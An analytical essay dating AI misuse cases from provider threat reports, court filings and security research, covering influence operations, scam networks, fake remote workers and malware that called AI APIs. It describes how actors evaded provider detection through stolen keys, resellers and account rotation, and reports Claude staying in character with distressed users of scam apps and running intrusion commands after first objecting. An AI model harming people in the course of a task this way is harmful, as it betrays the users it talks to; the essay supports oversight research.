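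The online evidence fits this account. According to the report, the operation had launched a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI found the hashtag online from late October. Someone created a YouTube channel for the campaign on 27 October, and an account on the art-sharing site Pixiv posted cartoons the same day. None of this material appears to have come from OpenAI's models. The posts therefore help date the campaign and make the user's claims more credible, but only the prompts show when the user was using ChatGPT.

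The two requests show that the user had access for at least about two weeks. OpenAI gives view counts as of 28 November, so it was examining the campaign by then, and the first signal came no later than about six weeks after the planning request. The ban came by 25 February 2026, when the report appeared, at most 133 days after 15 October. The user may have had access for longer, since they mainly asked for help with periodic status reports and could have started well before October.

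The same OpenAI report covers Rybar, a Russian media network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One of the ChatGPT users linked to it produced content in bulk for accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. In August, presumably 2025, this user pasted in an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked for comments about it. Three Telegram channels then posted three of the comments.

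The matched post dates from August, so the Rybar user had access by the end of that month. OpenAI banned the user before its report of 25 February, at most 208 days after 1 August. It was still collecting follower counts for the X accounts involved on 26 January, but it could have closed the ChatGPT accounts by then. The reach of matched posts can vary widely, even when they come from the same prompt. ChatGPT wrote seven tweets in response to one prompt, and six went out on different X accounts, with views ranging from 57 to over 150,000.

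The closest match between a prompt and a publication comes from an operation that OpenAI named Trolling Stone. Its users, spread across several countries, wrote comments defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some of the operation's articles appeared on Facebook pages that the operators had registered on 14 and 15 October 2025. On 26 October a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT, and it went online the next day. Another account generated comments that later appeared under a Rolling Stone Argentina post of 3 November.

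The use therefore probably lasted at least a week, although the operators could have written the comments in advance. Newspapers had reported Rudnev's arrest by 1 April 2025, about 330 days before OpenAI published its report, so the work on his case could not have lasted much longer than that. The same accounts could have been doing other work earlier.

OpenAI found another operation, No Bell, through a lead from Meta. A user probably based in Russia wrote articles about African politics, which news sites in several countries ran under the name of an academic who does not appear to exist. OpenAI's report links to a copy of one article that a web archive saved on 11 December 2025, so the user must have generated the text by then. The article could be older, because the archive's date may only be the day an investigator saved the page.

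### The two Chinese operations of June 2026

OpenAI's next report describes a cluster it called Data Center Bandwagon, whose users wrote posts blaming AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The report includes examples of the posts but no date for the onset, the first signal or the ban.

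The other cluster, Tech and Tariffs, produced comments and cartoons criticising American trade policy. OpenAI says some of the X accounts carrying this material date from late 2025. If late 2025 means October at the earliest, the posts on those accounts are at most 252 days older than the report of 10 June 2026. But the operators could have used ChatGPT for other accounts before then.

In late 2025, a connected group of X accounts began spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found that its models had written none of these posts, so they show that the network was active then, but not whether the ChatGPT accounts were already in use.

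### The operations of October 2026

The operators of the Russian campaign that OpenAI reported on 8 October used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news story about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country.

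According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed to have sent the fake email in May 2026. They must have written the report containing that claim in May or later, so at least one account was still open then, and the ban came no more than 160 days after 1 May.

OpenAI found that these operators sometimes took credit in their status reports for events they had nothing to do with. But they could only claim an event after it had happened, so even when the claim is false, the event's date is still the earliest possible date for the prompt.

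The Iranian operation published its articles under the names of seven invented journalists, and published more often after the US-Iran war began in 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT may not have helped with the first article, published in July 2025. CNA describes the ChatGPT work as refining articles about the US-Iran conflict, which fits the wartime articles better than the earliest ones. The operators could have written the first few without ChatGPT and started using it when they needed to produce more.

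### Can the provider see an operation before the public does?

Anthropic says it can often disrupt an influence operation before the operation launches, because it sees the planning and drafting early. This works only if the operators use the model early on and the provider notices and acts before the operators publish.

Some operators use the model early in an operation. The plan to discredit Takaichi reached ChatGPT about two weeks before the hashtag spread, and the Iranian propaganda bodies had Claude write manuals and campaign plans. Other operators start using it much later. Anthropic concluded that the Bangui operator had done most of the planning offline before sending a prompt. The Russians who targeted Peru mostly used ChatGPT to describe what they had already done, so even perfect monitoring of those reports would have come too late to stop those activities.

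Even when the material passes through the model before publication, the provider may have very little time to act. In the Trolling Stone case, the article went online the day after the user edited it.

Providers have a weaker record of acting in time. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, and Anthropic found that material from all nine had already appeared on social media, on websites or on air. Anthropic learned of two of them through tips, one from the investigators in the Bangui case and one from OpenAI about the Kenyan operator. OpenAI's lead on No Bell came from Meta, a social media company, which is the opposite of the order Anthropic describes.

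Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network early, before the network could build an authentic audience. The mismatch arises partly because "early" here refers to the audience. By then the sites had already published almost 9,000 articles, and at least 81 days had passed since the near-identical Congo stories, assuming the ban fell within the reporting period.

It is also hard to tell whether the disruption kept the audience small. Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories, from content confined to one community on one platform to the widest public impact. Anthropic put four of its nine operations in the lowest two categories, but many influence operations fail even when no AI company intervenes. The Takaichi campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, and by 28 November none of the videos on its YouTube channel had more than four views.

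Anthropic may have stopped other operations earlier without publishing them, since it chose its most notable cases and an operation that never posted anything would give it less to write about. Its best published example of an early ban is in the report's surveillance section. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for a commercial intelligence firm called S2T. The user had generated more than 255 fake social media personas, and Anthropic believes it closed the account before anyone used them. That seems right, though Anthropic's evidence is that it found no sign of the personas in use, and it can't see everything that happens outside Claude.

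## Scam networks and fraudulent job applicants

Scams leave fewer public traces than influence operations because most of the work happens in private messages. Outsiders can find the advertisement or fake website, but rarely the conversations that follow. Scammers and fake job applicants also make much the same chatbot requests as other users, so the company that runs the chatbot may need outside help to notice them.

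### Why the first signal often comes from outside

In OpenAI's October 2025 report, Nimmo and colleagues describe a "gray zone" of requests that can be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. The scammers mostly asked ChatGPT for simple work like translation. A flirtatious message in Japanese might come from a scammer or from someone with a Japanese-speaking partner, and many honest applicants want a CV that fits a job advertisement. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than single requests. Patterns take time to form, so some delay in detection is probably unavoidable.

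Even when a message is obviously part of a scam, the person entering it into a chatbot may not be the scammer. Someone who pastes in a suspicious job offer may well be its target. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them.

Some scammers reveal what they do in their prompts. Workers at a centre probably in Myanmar asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. In a Cambodian network that OpenAI reported in February 2026, a user asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

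Unlike AI providers, messaging companies can see one account contacting many strangers, and those strangers can complain to them. OpenAI's June 2025 report (Nimmo et al.) reproduces a job offer that scammers sent to eight phone numbers at once. The recipient had none of the other numbers in their contacts, and one person left the group immediately. In ChatGPT's logs, the offer would have appeared as a few lines of advertising copy.

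But messaging companies don't see every stage of a scam either. According to Meta, a scam may start by text message or on a dating app and then move to social media and payment platforms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This is one reason the companies share leads with each other.

### OpenAI's scam cases

OpenAI doesn't say when the scammers in any of these cases first used ChatGPT, or when it first suspected them. It doesn't give exact dates for the bans either, but most can be dated to within a few months.

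| Operation | Published | Trigger | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scam, Cambodia | February 2025 | Not stated | October or November 2024 |
| Fake-review jobs, Cambodia | February 2025 | Tip from Meta | Probably October 2024 to February 2025 |
| Wrong Number, Cambodia | June 2025 | Possibly a text message to an OpenAI investigator | February to June 2025 |
| Scam centres in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | 7 October 2025 | Possibly a text message in one case, otherwise not stated | July to October 2025 |
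| Date Bait, Cambodia | 25 February 2026 | Not stated | By 25 February 2026 |
| False Witness, Cambodia | 25 February 2026 | Not stated | By 25 February 2026 |
| Poipet network, Cambodia | 31 July 2026 | Lead from WhatsApp | January to July 2026 |

The romance scam has the narrowest range. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI lists it among the cases disrupted since its previous report in October 2024. OpenAI banned the accounts and then shared its findings with other companies. Meta investigated and traced the activity to a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia". The web address of Meta's post dates it to November 2024, so the ban came by the end of that month, at least 63 days before OpenAI published the case. If the compound was new, the misuse may have been fairly recent too, though the same people could have used ChatGPT elsewhere before.

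The scammers' public comments don't show when the operation started, because OpenAI doesn't give their dates. They were often replies to middle-aged men's posts about golf, but some of those posts were already months or years old, so the posts' dates don't help either. OpenAI does say that the scammers quickly tried to move their targets to a more private messaging app, often within a few days. A detector that took two weeks to flag the accounts would therefore have missed the public stage of many of these conversations.

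The fake-review scam offered Urdu speakers high pay for writing five-star reviews of luxury brands. Recruits practised on a "training account", writing 25 to 35 reviews a day, and watched their supposed earnings grow. They then had to pay an "activation fee" to withdraw the money. In some of the ChatGPT conversations, the scammers were already pressing for payment, so they probably had access for at least several days. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from Meta, but doesn't say when the tip arrived.

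OpenAI named the Wrong Number scam after a text message that the scammers had sent to what looked like a random set of British phone numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. If this message started the investigation, which isn't clear, OpenAI found the network partly by luck. OpenAI says it disrupted the scam "swiftly" but doesn't give a number of days. By then some of the recruits were demanding refunds, so the scam had been running long enough for people to pay and realise that something was wrong.

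News coverage could make the Wrong Number ban look later than it was. Meta announced in August 2025 that it had worked with OpenAI against a Cambodian scam centre. According to the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says*, the scammers offered cash for likes on social media posts to promote a fake scooter-rental pyramid scheme. Wrong Number also offered money for likes, and one of the companies it claimed to represent was called Lightning Shared Scooter Co. The two may well be the same operation, in which case OpenAI had banned the accounts by the time it published its June report, more than a month before The Philadelphia Inquirer covered Meta's announcement on 7 August.

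One of the Cambodian operations in the October 2025 report happened to text an OpenAI investigator. The message led to a WhatsApp group where about half a dozen accounts chatted about investing, one posing as an expert and the others as investors. The scammers had written the whole conversation themselves and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

WhatsApp then banned the groups, and the scammers generated messages that blamed the ban on false reports by a competitor. OpenAI's wording suggests that they wrote these messages with ChatGPT. If so, they still had access after WhatsApp's ban, although OpenAI doesn't say for how long. An OpenAI investigator was receiving the scammers' messages by then, so at least part of that time probably counts as response time. OpenAI may have left the accounts open to learn more about the network, or it may not yet have found them all.

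For the two scams of February 2026, the bans have no stated trigger and no clear earliest date. One of them, Date Bait, used social media advertisements for a fake dating agency, Klub Romantis, to draw in Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a receptionist passed them on to human scammers, who pushed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, an estimate based on the scammers' own messages, which OpenAI couldn't verify. The monthly rate doesn't show how long the network had access, but it does show how many more people could be defrauded when a ban is slow.

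False Witness targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms and offered to recover the losses for a fee. OpenAI links the case to an alert that the FBI published on 13 August 2025, 196 days before OpenAI's report. The alert updated a June 2024 alert in which the FBI put reported losses to fake law firms between February 2023 and February 2024 at more than $9.9 million.

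These dates show how long this type of fraud has existed, but not when this group started committing it or using ChatGPT. Many gangs could have been running the same scheme in 2023. But OpenAI writes that the FBI's alert was about "this scam", so the group may have been active by August 2025, whether or not it was using a chatbot by then.

The Poipet network, which OpenAI reported in July 2026 after a lead from WhatsApp, ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. Based on the scammers' messages, OpenAI thinks the network may have contacted hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars. The accounts also held records of workers' debts, fines and loan repayments, and conversations about visa overstays, escape attempts and detention. Some of the people typing the messages may have been trafficking victims.

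Loan repayments and overstayed visas suggest the centre had been running for months. It may not have been using ChatGPT for that long, since a manager could have entered old records in one afternoon. WhatsApp's lead may also have reached OpenAI before 2026, because "earlier this year" refers only to the disruption.

### Two weeks of GTG-15001

Anthropic gave detailed counts for its largest published scam case, but no dates for the onset, the first signal or the ban. GTG-15001, an app studio in China, ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas run by Claude. The rest belonged to paid workers who could appear on video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps look genuine.

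In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or about 94 per person on average. Users had a limited allowance of messages and paid for more, so longer conversations could earn the studio more money. Anthropic does not say how much users spent.

The two weeks are only the period of observation, so the studio used Claude for at least that long. The operation almost certainly began earlier, because the studio also used Claude to build the apps, and at least some of them had to exist before anyone could chat on them.

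The number of messages sent before the ban depends heavily on the end date. If the window began on 1 April and Anthropic banned the studio on 31 August, the last day of its reporting period, the personas could have been active for 152 days, counting only from the start of the window. At the April rate, they would have sent about 26 million messages. If Anthropic acted as soon as the window closed, the total from the start of the window would be the 2.36 million it reported. The case study does not show which figure is closer to the truth.

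The lifetimes of individual accounts wouldn't show how long the misuse lasted either. The studio got its access through resellers and kept changing accounts, and Anthropic writes that its broader checks for account abuse often shut down accounts of this kind. Anthropic may have closed many of them within days while the apps kept running on new ones. The misuse may therefore have lasted much longer than any single account, unlike in the Russian drone case, where the accounts were older than the misuse.

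Anthropic doesn't say what drew its attention to the studio. The conversations contained little evidence of the scam, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and neither the payments nor the claim that the personas were human appeared in the chats. In some of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including ones with users who were seriously ill or in distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Checking for such reasoning might have given an earlier warning, although Anthropic found only a few examples.

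In an earlier case, from its August 2025 report, Anthropic followed a lead from an independent researcher to a Telegram bot that helped romance scammers write to their targets and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the bot's operator had access to Claude.

The same report covers a shop for stolen credit cards, a service selling false identities, and a criminal who used Claude to profile people from stolen browser data. Anthropic doesn't give a date for the start of the misuse or for the ban in any of the three cases.

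### Remote workers with false identities

Fraudulent job applicants have even more reason to send ordinary requests, because once hired they have ordinary work to do. In the best-known schemes, North Korea uses false identities to place IT workers in foreign companies and takes their wages. These workers are separate from the North Korean malware group whose accounts Anthropic closed before the group sent any prompts.

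In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned dozens of accounts linked to a fraudulent job applicant scheme. The users made up applicants, wrote their CVs and created other fake people to give them references. Some apparently got jobs, then used ChatGPT to write code, answer colleagues and invent excuses for avoiding video calls. OpenAI gives no dates for the use before or after hiring and doesn't say how long anyone kept a job.

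The June 2025 report has even less evidence about employment. Nimmo and colleagues distinguish core operators, who tried to automate CV writing, from contractors, who probably completed the applications. The core operators also looked for people in the United States to receive company laptops and keep them running for remote use. Some users asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country, which suggests that at least a few applicants had been hired or expected to be.

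OpenAI disrupted these accounts in roughly the three months before the report, but doesn't say what led it to them or when they were first active. It also says it couldn't judge whether the schemes had succeeded.

Anthropic instead discovered a large number of accounts through recent public reporting and found more through private exchanges of threat intelligence. Other people had therefore described the scheme before Anthropic connected it to these accounts, and some of the workers had probably been using Claude for weeks or longer. Anthropic later improved its tools for checking accounts against known traces of malicious groups, which may mean that it could have found some of these accounts earlier with existing information.

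Anthropic's August 2025 report contains the most direct evidence that the workers used a model on the job. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude was consistent with active employment. In a separate breakdown by task, 10 per cent was interview preparation and the rest was programming. Anthropic concluded that the workers couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally without help. In one of its simulated examples, a user asks what a message about the first picnic of the season means.

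But 80 per cent is a share of activity, so it can't be converted into months. A worker who sent 50 prompts while looking for a job and 200 in the first two weeks of work would have the same share as one who sent 500 and then 2,000 over a year. The figure also covers the whole group, so a few people in long-term jobs could account for much of it.

Anthropic writes that the workers were "successfully maintaining" jobs, some of them, according to public reporting, at Fortune 500 companies. That suggests they held the jobs for more than a few days, but the report doesn't give any hiring or dismissal dates.

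A ban wouldn't necessarily have ended the workers' employment either. If they depended on Claude as heavily as Anthropic believes, they would have needed a replacement quickly, but other companies' chatbots could do much of the same work.

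## Misuse dated from victims' logs, malware samples and court filings

Hacking often leaves dated records that the AI provider doesn't control. A victim's computers log which programs connected to which addresses, and security firms collect copies of the malware they find. A company that sues its attackers has to tell the court roughly when the attacks happened. In one case, an attacker left long conversations with Claude where strangers could find them.

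These records are most useful when the provider has published few dates. But many show when the hacking happened rather than when a model was used, and some contain mistakes.

### Stolen keys to Microsoft's AI service

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud computing service. In 2024 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 got into it with Azure customers' API keys. Its members made sexual images of celebrities, among other things, and sold the access to others. The customers had left their keys exposed in public places, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025).

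Most of the dates below come from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which presents the company's allegations to a federal court in Virginia. The filing date comes from CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | The group devises its scheme |
| 26 July 2024 | Earliest activity that Microsoft dates |
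| Late July 2024 | Microsoft discovers the misuse |
| 18 August 2024 | Last day of the period in which Microsoft says the group repeatedly sent stolen keys |
| 17 September 2024 | Latest activity with an exact date |
| 19 December 2024 | Microsoft sues ten unnamed people |
| By 11 January 2025 | The court unseals the case |
| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft names four defendants |

The complaint is still the provider's account, and it contains allegations rather than court findings. It is more precise than most threat reports, probably because Microsoft had to say when each alleged fraud took place. Its signature page is wrongly dated 2024, although the court's stamp shows 2025, and one sentence describes the group's communications as continuing until "at least January 2025 DATE", apparently because nobody filled in the day.

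26 July may well be the day Microsoft noticed the group rather than the day the misuse began, so the detection lag is unknown. According to a Microsoft article of May 2025, the first sign came on a Friday afternoon in July, when Phillip Misner, who runs the company's AI incident team, learned that someone was making sexualised images with a customer's stolen key. The complaint puts the discovery in late July, and 26 July was the last Friday of the month.

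Microsoft may not have been able to work out when the misuse began. According to the complaint, Azure stores prompts and outputs for at most 30 days. If Microsoft discovered the misuse on 26 July, the oldest prompts it could read were from 26 June. Billing records may have gone back further and could have shown a sudden rise in a customer's use, but not what anyone had asked for. A company that deletes prompts this quickly may be unable to tell when a long operation began, even if it wants to.

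The evidence is better for how long the misuse continued after it was discovered. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the criminals' access "upon discovery". Microsoft may have revoked each key as soon as it was discovered, but the group still had access. Misner's team revoked the first key and soon saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board. According to the complaint, the scheme ran until at least September and would have continued if Microsoft had not replaced the affected customers' keys. If the group was still using stolen keys on 17 September, it had been using them for at least 53 days, and nearly all of that was probably response time.

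Like the ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking hacktivist, Storm-2139 used other people's keys, so each revocation removed only part of its access, which probably explains some of the delay. Microsoft also alleges that the group targeted other AI providers, including Google, so its members could have continued elsewhere after losing access to Azure.

The lawsuit also produced evidence that a ban would not have. Microsoft seized a website that the group depended on, and once the case became public, suspected members began sending the company's lawyers tips about one another. One email claimed that a proxy, a server that relayed requests to the AI service, had more than 3,500 users. The sender was trying to blame someone else, so the number isn't reliable. But such tips helped Microsoft identify the people it named in February 2025, which was 216 days after the first date in the complaint.

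### A backdoor that used OpenAI as a letterbox

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes another case, which the company's incident responders found in July 2025. The intruders had installed a backdoor, malware that gave them lasting, hidden access. They left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The malware fetched the commands through the Assistants API, an interface meant for building custom chatbots, ran them on the victim's computer and posted the results back to the account.

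The intruders don't seem to have used any of OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Microsoft investigated together and found that the account had made only limited API calls. Strictly speaking, then, there was no period of model use to measure, and the nearest equivalent is the time from the malware's first call to OpenAI until OpenAI disabled the key and the account.

Neither end of that interval has a date. Microsoft says the intruders had been in the network for "several months" before its responders arrived, but they could have added the backdoor at any point. There is some reason to think they added it early. The responders had already found web shells, small programs planted on servers to run an attacker's commands, and then looked for whatever connected them to the outside. SesameOp was one of the files that could have made that connection. If it did so from the start, the intruders used OpenAI's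 service for about as long as they were in the network. They may equally have used another tool first and replaced it with SesameOp.

OpenAI acted on a tip from Microsoft sometime between July and 3 November 2025, when Microsoft published the case. The tip probably came after the first day, since the responders had to take the malware apart to see what it was doing. OpenAI took at most 125 days, counting from 1 July.

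OpenAI could probably have dated the first contact more precisely. When the malware ran on a new computer, it created an entry under that computer's name in the OpenAI account. If OpenAI recorded when each entry appeared, it would have a start date for every infected computer. Microsoft's report on the joint investigation doesn't include a start date.

Other victims might be able to date the misuse without any help or published report from OpenAI. Microsoft published a search that its security customers can run on their own logs to count the days on which each program contacted OpenAI's API. If an unfamiliar program had done so on 60 different days, that would suggest at least two months of activity. The organisation would need to have kept its logs for that long, and somebody would first have to suspect a break-in.

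### The theft of Mexican government data

The best evidence on the attack on Mexican government bodies is the attacker's own material, which was publicly accessible and included extensive conversations with Claude. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found it while testing new ways of observing hackers online. Such evidence is rare because usually only the provider can see the prompts.

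Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records and government employees' login details. Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks.

Press and industry articles based on Gambit's work give three different lengths for the campaign.

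| Source | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal | From December 2025 | Roughly a month |
| SOCRadar | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | About seven or eight weeks |
| Live Science | December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Two and a half months |

The length in the middle row is calculated from the dates in SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026). If "late December" means the 21st or later and "mid-February" means the 15th, the campaign lasted 46 to 56 days. The longest figure, from Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, is correct only if the campaign started around 1 December.

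The shortest and oldest figure, a month, appeared in February 2026, when Gambit first described the attack. SOCRadar and Live Science wrote after Gambit's technical report of 10 April. Gambit may have found more activity as it worked through the material, or the month might cover only part of the operation, such as the conversations with Claude. Seven or eight weeks seems the best estimate because it has the most specific dates and was published after the full report.

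Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It gave no dates, but outside evidence allows estimates of the detection lag and the response time. Gambit recovered the material in February, according to Smart Water Magazine's *Cybersecurity firm Dragos finds AI models helped attackers*, so its message reached Anthropic on 1 February at the earliest. If that message was the first signal, the detection lag was at least 32 days, because the attacker had started by 31 December. The response time was then at most 24 days, because the ban came by 25 February, when the news article appeared.

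All of this assumes that Gambit was the trigger. Anthropic could have noticed something earlier and not mentioned it. There were signs to notice, because Claude at first objected to what the attacker wanted, told them that instructions to delete logs were "red flags", and later refused some requests. But a refusal in a chat counts as a first signal only if it reaches a person or system that can act on the account. Anthropic's representative said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had built-in probes that could disrupt misuse, which suggests that the company saw room for improvement.

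The attacker also used OpenAI's models, but accounts differ on what they contributed. OpenAI said that it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to help. Gambit said that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the chances of detection. A second security firm, Dragos, analysed more than 350 files from the operation, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the attacker giving OpenAI's models analytical work while Claude planned the intrusions and developed the tools. OpenAI's models may have refused some requests and answered others. OpenAI banned the accounts and thanked Gambit for getting in touch, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI had identified the accounts before then.

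Few victims have said anything that helps confirm the dates. Mexico's electoral institute told reporters that it hadn't identified any breach in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at several public bodies, but those breaches may be unrelated. The most specific date for any one victim is that of Monterrey's water utility, where the attacker broke into the office network in January and then tried to reach the systems that control physical equipment. Dragos examined that intrusion at Gambit's request, so its analysis isn't a fully independent check.

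Gambit also had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it published the research alongside the news that it had raised $61 million. That isn't a reason to reject its dates, because both AI companies banned accounts after hearing from it, which they would be unlikely to have done if the conversations had been fake.

The operation may not have ended in February. Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, discusses Gambit's findings alongside later activity by attackers who also used several AI models. It lists security certificates that attackers obtained for their servers on 27 February, 20 April and 19 June 2026. Like domain registrations, these certificates don't show when anyone used a model, and similar methods alone wouldn't prove the same person was responsible.

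### A phishing group with two outside names

OpenAI's October 2025 report described a set of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote phishing emails and worked on malware. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a web page about the case, connects the accounts to activity that two security firms track, Volexity as UTA0388 and Proofpoint as UNK_DROPPITCH. The users wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI thought this fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence.

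OpenAI gives no date for the start of the misuse, the first signal of it or the ban. The ban probably came between July and early October 2025, as with the Russian-speaking malware group in the same report. OpenAI also doesn't say who first noticed the accounts. It found that at least one email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. That match could have led OpenAI to the accounts, or its investigators could have made the connection afterwards to confirm who the users were.

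The dates of the phishing campaigns don't reliably show when the group began using ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the users were mostly trying to save time in "existing workflows", so they had probably been sending phishing emails before they used ChatGPT. A message from the matching address would show that the sender had the address that day, but they could have opened the ChatGPT account months later. An email that matched ChatGPT's output would be better evidence, as in the Rybar case.

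The malware is a weaker link of the same kind. Some of the code the users developed with ChatGPT resembled a program that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick. OpenAI describes an overlap in how the code worked, not an exact match, so the date of a security firm's first copy of the program wouldn't show when the users used ChatGPT either.

The users were also looking into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to automate mass phishing. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they went ahead. If they did, a phishing campaign that continued after the ban would not show that they still had access to ChatGPT, even if the ban was well dated.

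### Malware that called Gemini

In early June 2025, Google's analysts identified malware that they named PROMPTFLUX, a dropper (a program that installs other software) containing an API key for Gemini. It was designed to use Gemini to rewrite its own code repeatedly, every hour in one version, to make it harder for antivirus programs to recognise. Google Threat Intelligence Group published the case on 5 November 2025 and judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and couldn't yet compromise a victim's device.

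Malware samples can provide several kinds of date. Many compiled programs record when someone built them, although an attacker can fake this. PROMPTFLUX was a plain-text script, so it would not have had a build date. Shared malware collections usually record when someone first uploaded a file, and the author must have finished it by then. The name of the AI model in the code can also give an earliest date. PROMPTFLUX called Gemini 1.5 Flash, so that part of its code can't be older than that model.

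Google's description of PROMPTFLUX gives only one date, early June, when analysts identified it. The author had written at least one version by then, and possibly much earlier. It is less certain that the malware had ever used Gemini. The samples contained code for calling the model and saving its answers, but the author had disabled the function that would have replaced the malware's own code. Someone may have tested the calls many times or hardly at all.

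Google could probably have settled this from its own records. A key inside a sample identifies a customer account, and the provider can look up when that key first worked and how often anyone used it. Outsiders who find the same sample can't see that history. Google both found the sample and provided the model, but it gave no date for the first call.

Google also doesn't say when it disabled the "assets" connected to the malware, a term that presumably includes the key. It could have acted on the day it found PROMPTFLUX or as late as 5 November, so the response time could be anything from 0 to 157 days. A short response time seems more likely because disabling a known key takes little work, though analysts sometimes leave a key active to see what else it leads to.

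That same June, Google saw APT28, a group of Russian government hackers, using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against targets in Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported the malware under the name LAMEHUG. The malware used an AI model, Qwen, to write commands that collected documents and system information from the victim's computer. It reached Qwen, probably with stolen credentials, through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models made by others. As with PROMPTFLUX, the discovery shows only that the misuse had begun by June. Google did not run the service that handled the malware's requests, so it would not have had the logs to date the first one.

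### Whose misuse gets an outside date

Outside records cover only misuse in which someone breaks into a network, releases malware or steals a key whose owner might complain. The researcher who planned avian influenza experiments with Claude did none of these things, and neither did the Russian team that built software for attack drones. Outsiders probably could not have known about either case if Anthropic had not published it.

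Even among hackers, the cases that outsiders find are unlikely to be typical. The attacker in Mexico left conversations in the open, and a more careful person might have used Claude for just as long without Gambit finding out. Careless attackers may also be easier for providers to catch, which would tend to shorten their access. But outsiders can tip off a provider only about cases it hasn't already stopped, and those would tend to be longer. There are too few cases to tell which effect is stronger.

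Tips that start with a victim also tend to come late. In the SesameOp case, the intruders had been inside the network for months before anyone called in Microsoft, and Microsoft could have told OpenAI about the malware only after that. In the Storm-2139 case, by contrast, Microsoft itself noticed the stolen key, perhaps on the first day of misuse that it could date, but still needed weeks to shut the group out.

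Some malware can use AI without the attacker having an AI account or key. Google found that one program, QUIETVAULT, searched for passwords and other secrets using AI tools already installed on the victim's computer. If those tools sent their requests to a commercial provider, the provider would have had no malicious account to ban, and the best record of when the misuse began would probably have been on the victim's machine.

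## State-linked actors in reports that date no single case

For most state-linked users, outsiders have only what the provider chose to publish, with no victim's logs or court filings to supplement it. The provider usually gives the group's name, a description of what it asked the model to do and a sentence about closing its accounts.

### The five groups of February 2024

The pattern goes back to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (14 February 2024). OpenAI said it had closed accounts linked to five groups, which it listed under Microsoft's names for them.

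| Group | Country | What it used OpenAI's services for |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools, debugging code, writing text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies, coding |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Building apps and websites, writing text probably meant for phishing |
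| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, studying known software flaws |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Researching satellite communications and radar imaging, scripting |

OpenAI wrote that it had terminated the "identified" accounts, so a group could have kept others that OpenAI hadn't found. It didn't say when it closed any of the accounts or when any of the groups started using its models. The tasks are little help in estimating how long the groups had access, because a skilled user could have finished most of them in a few days or spread them over a year.

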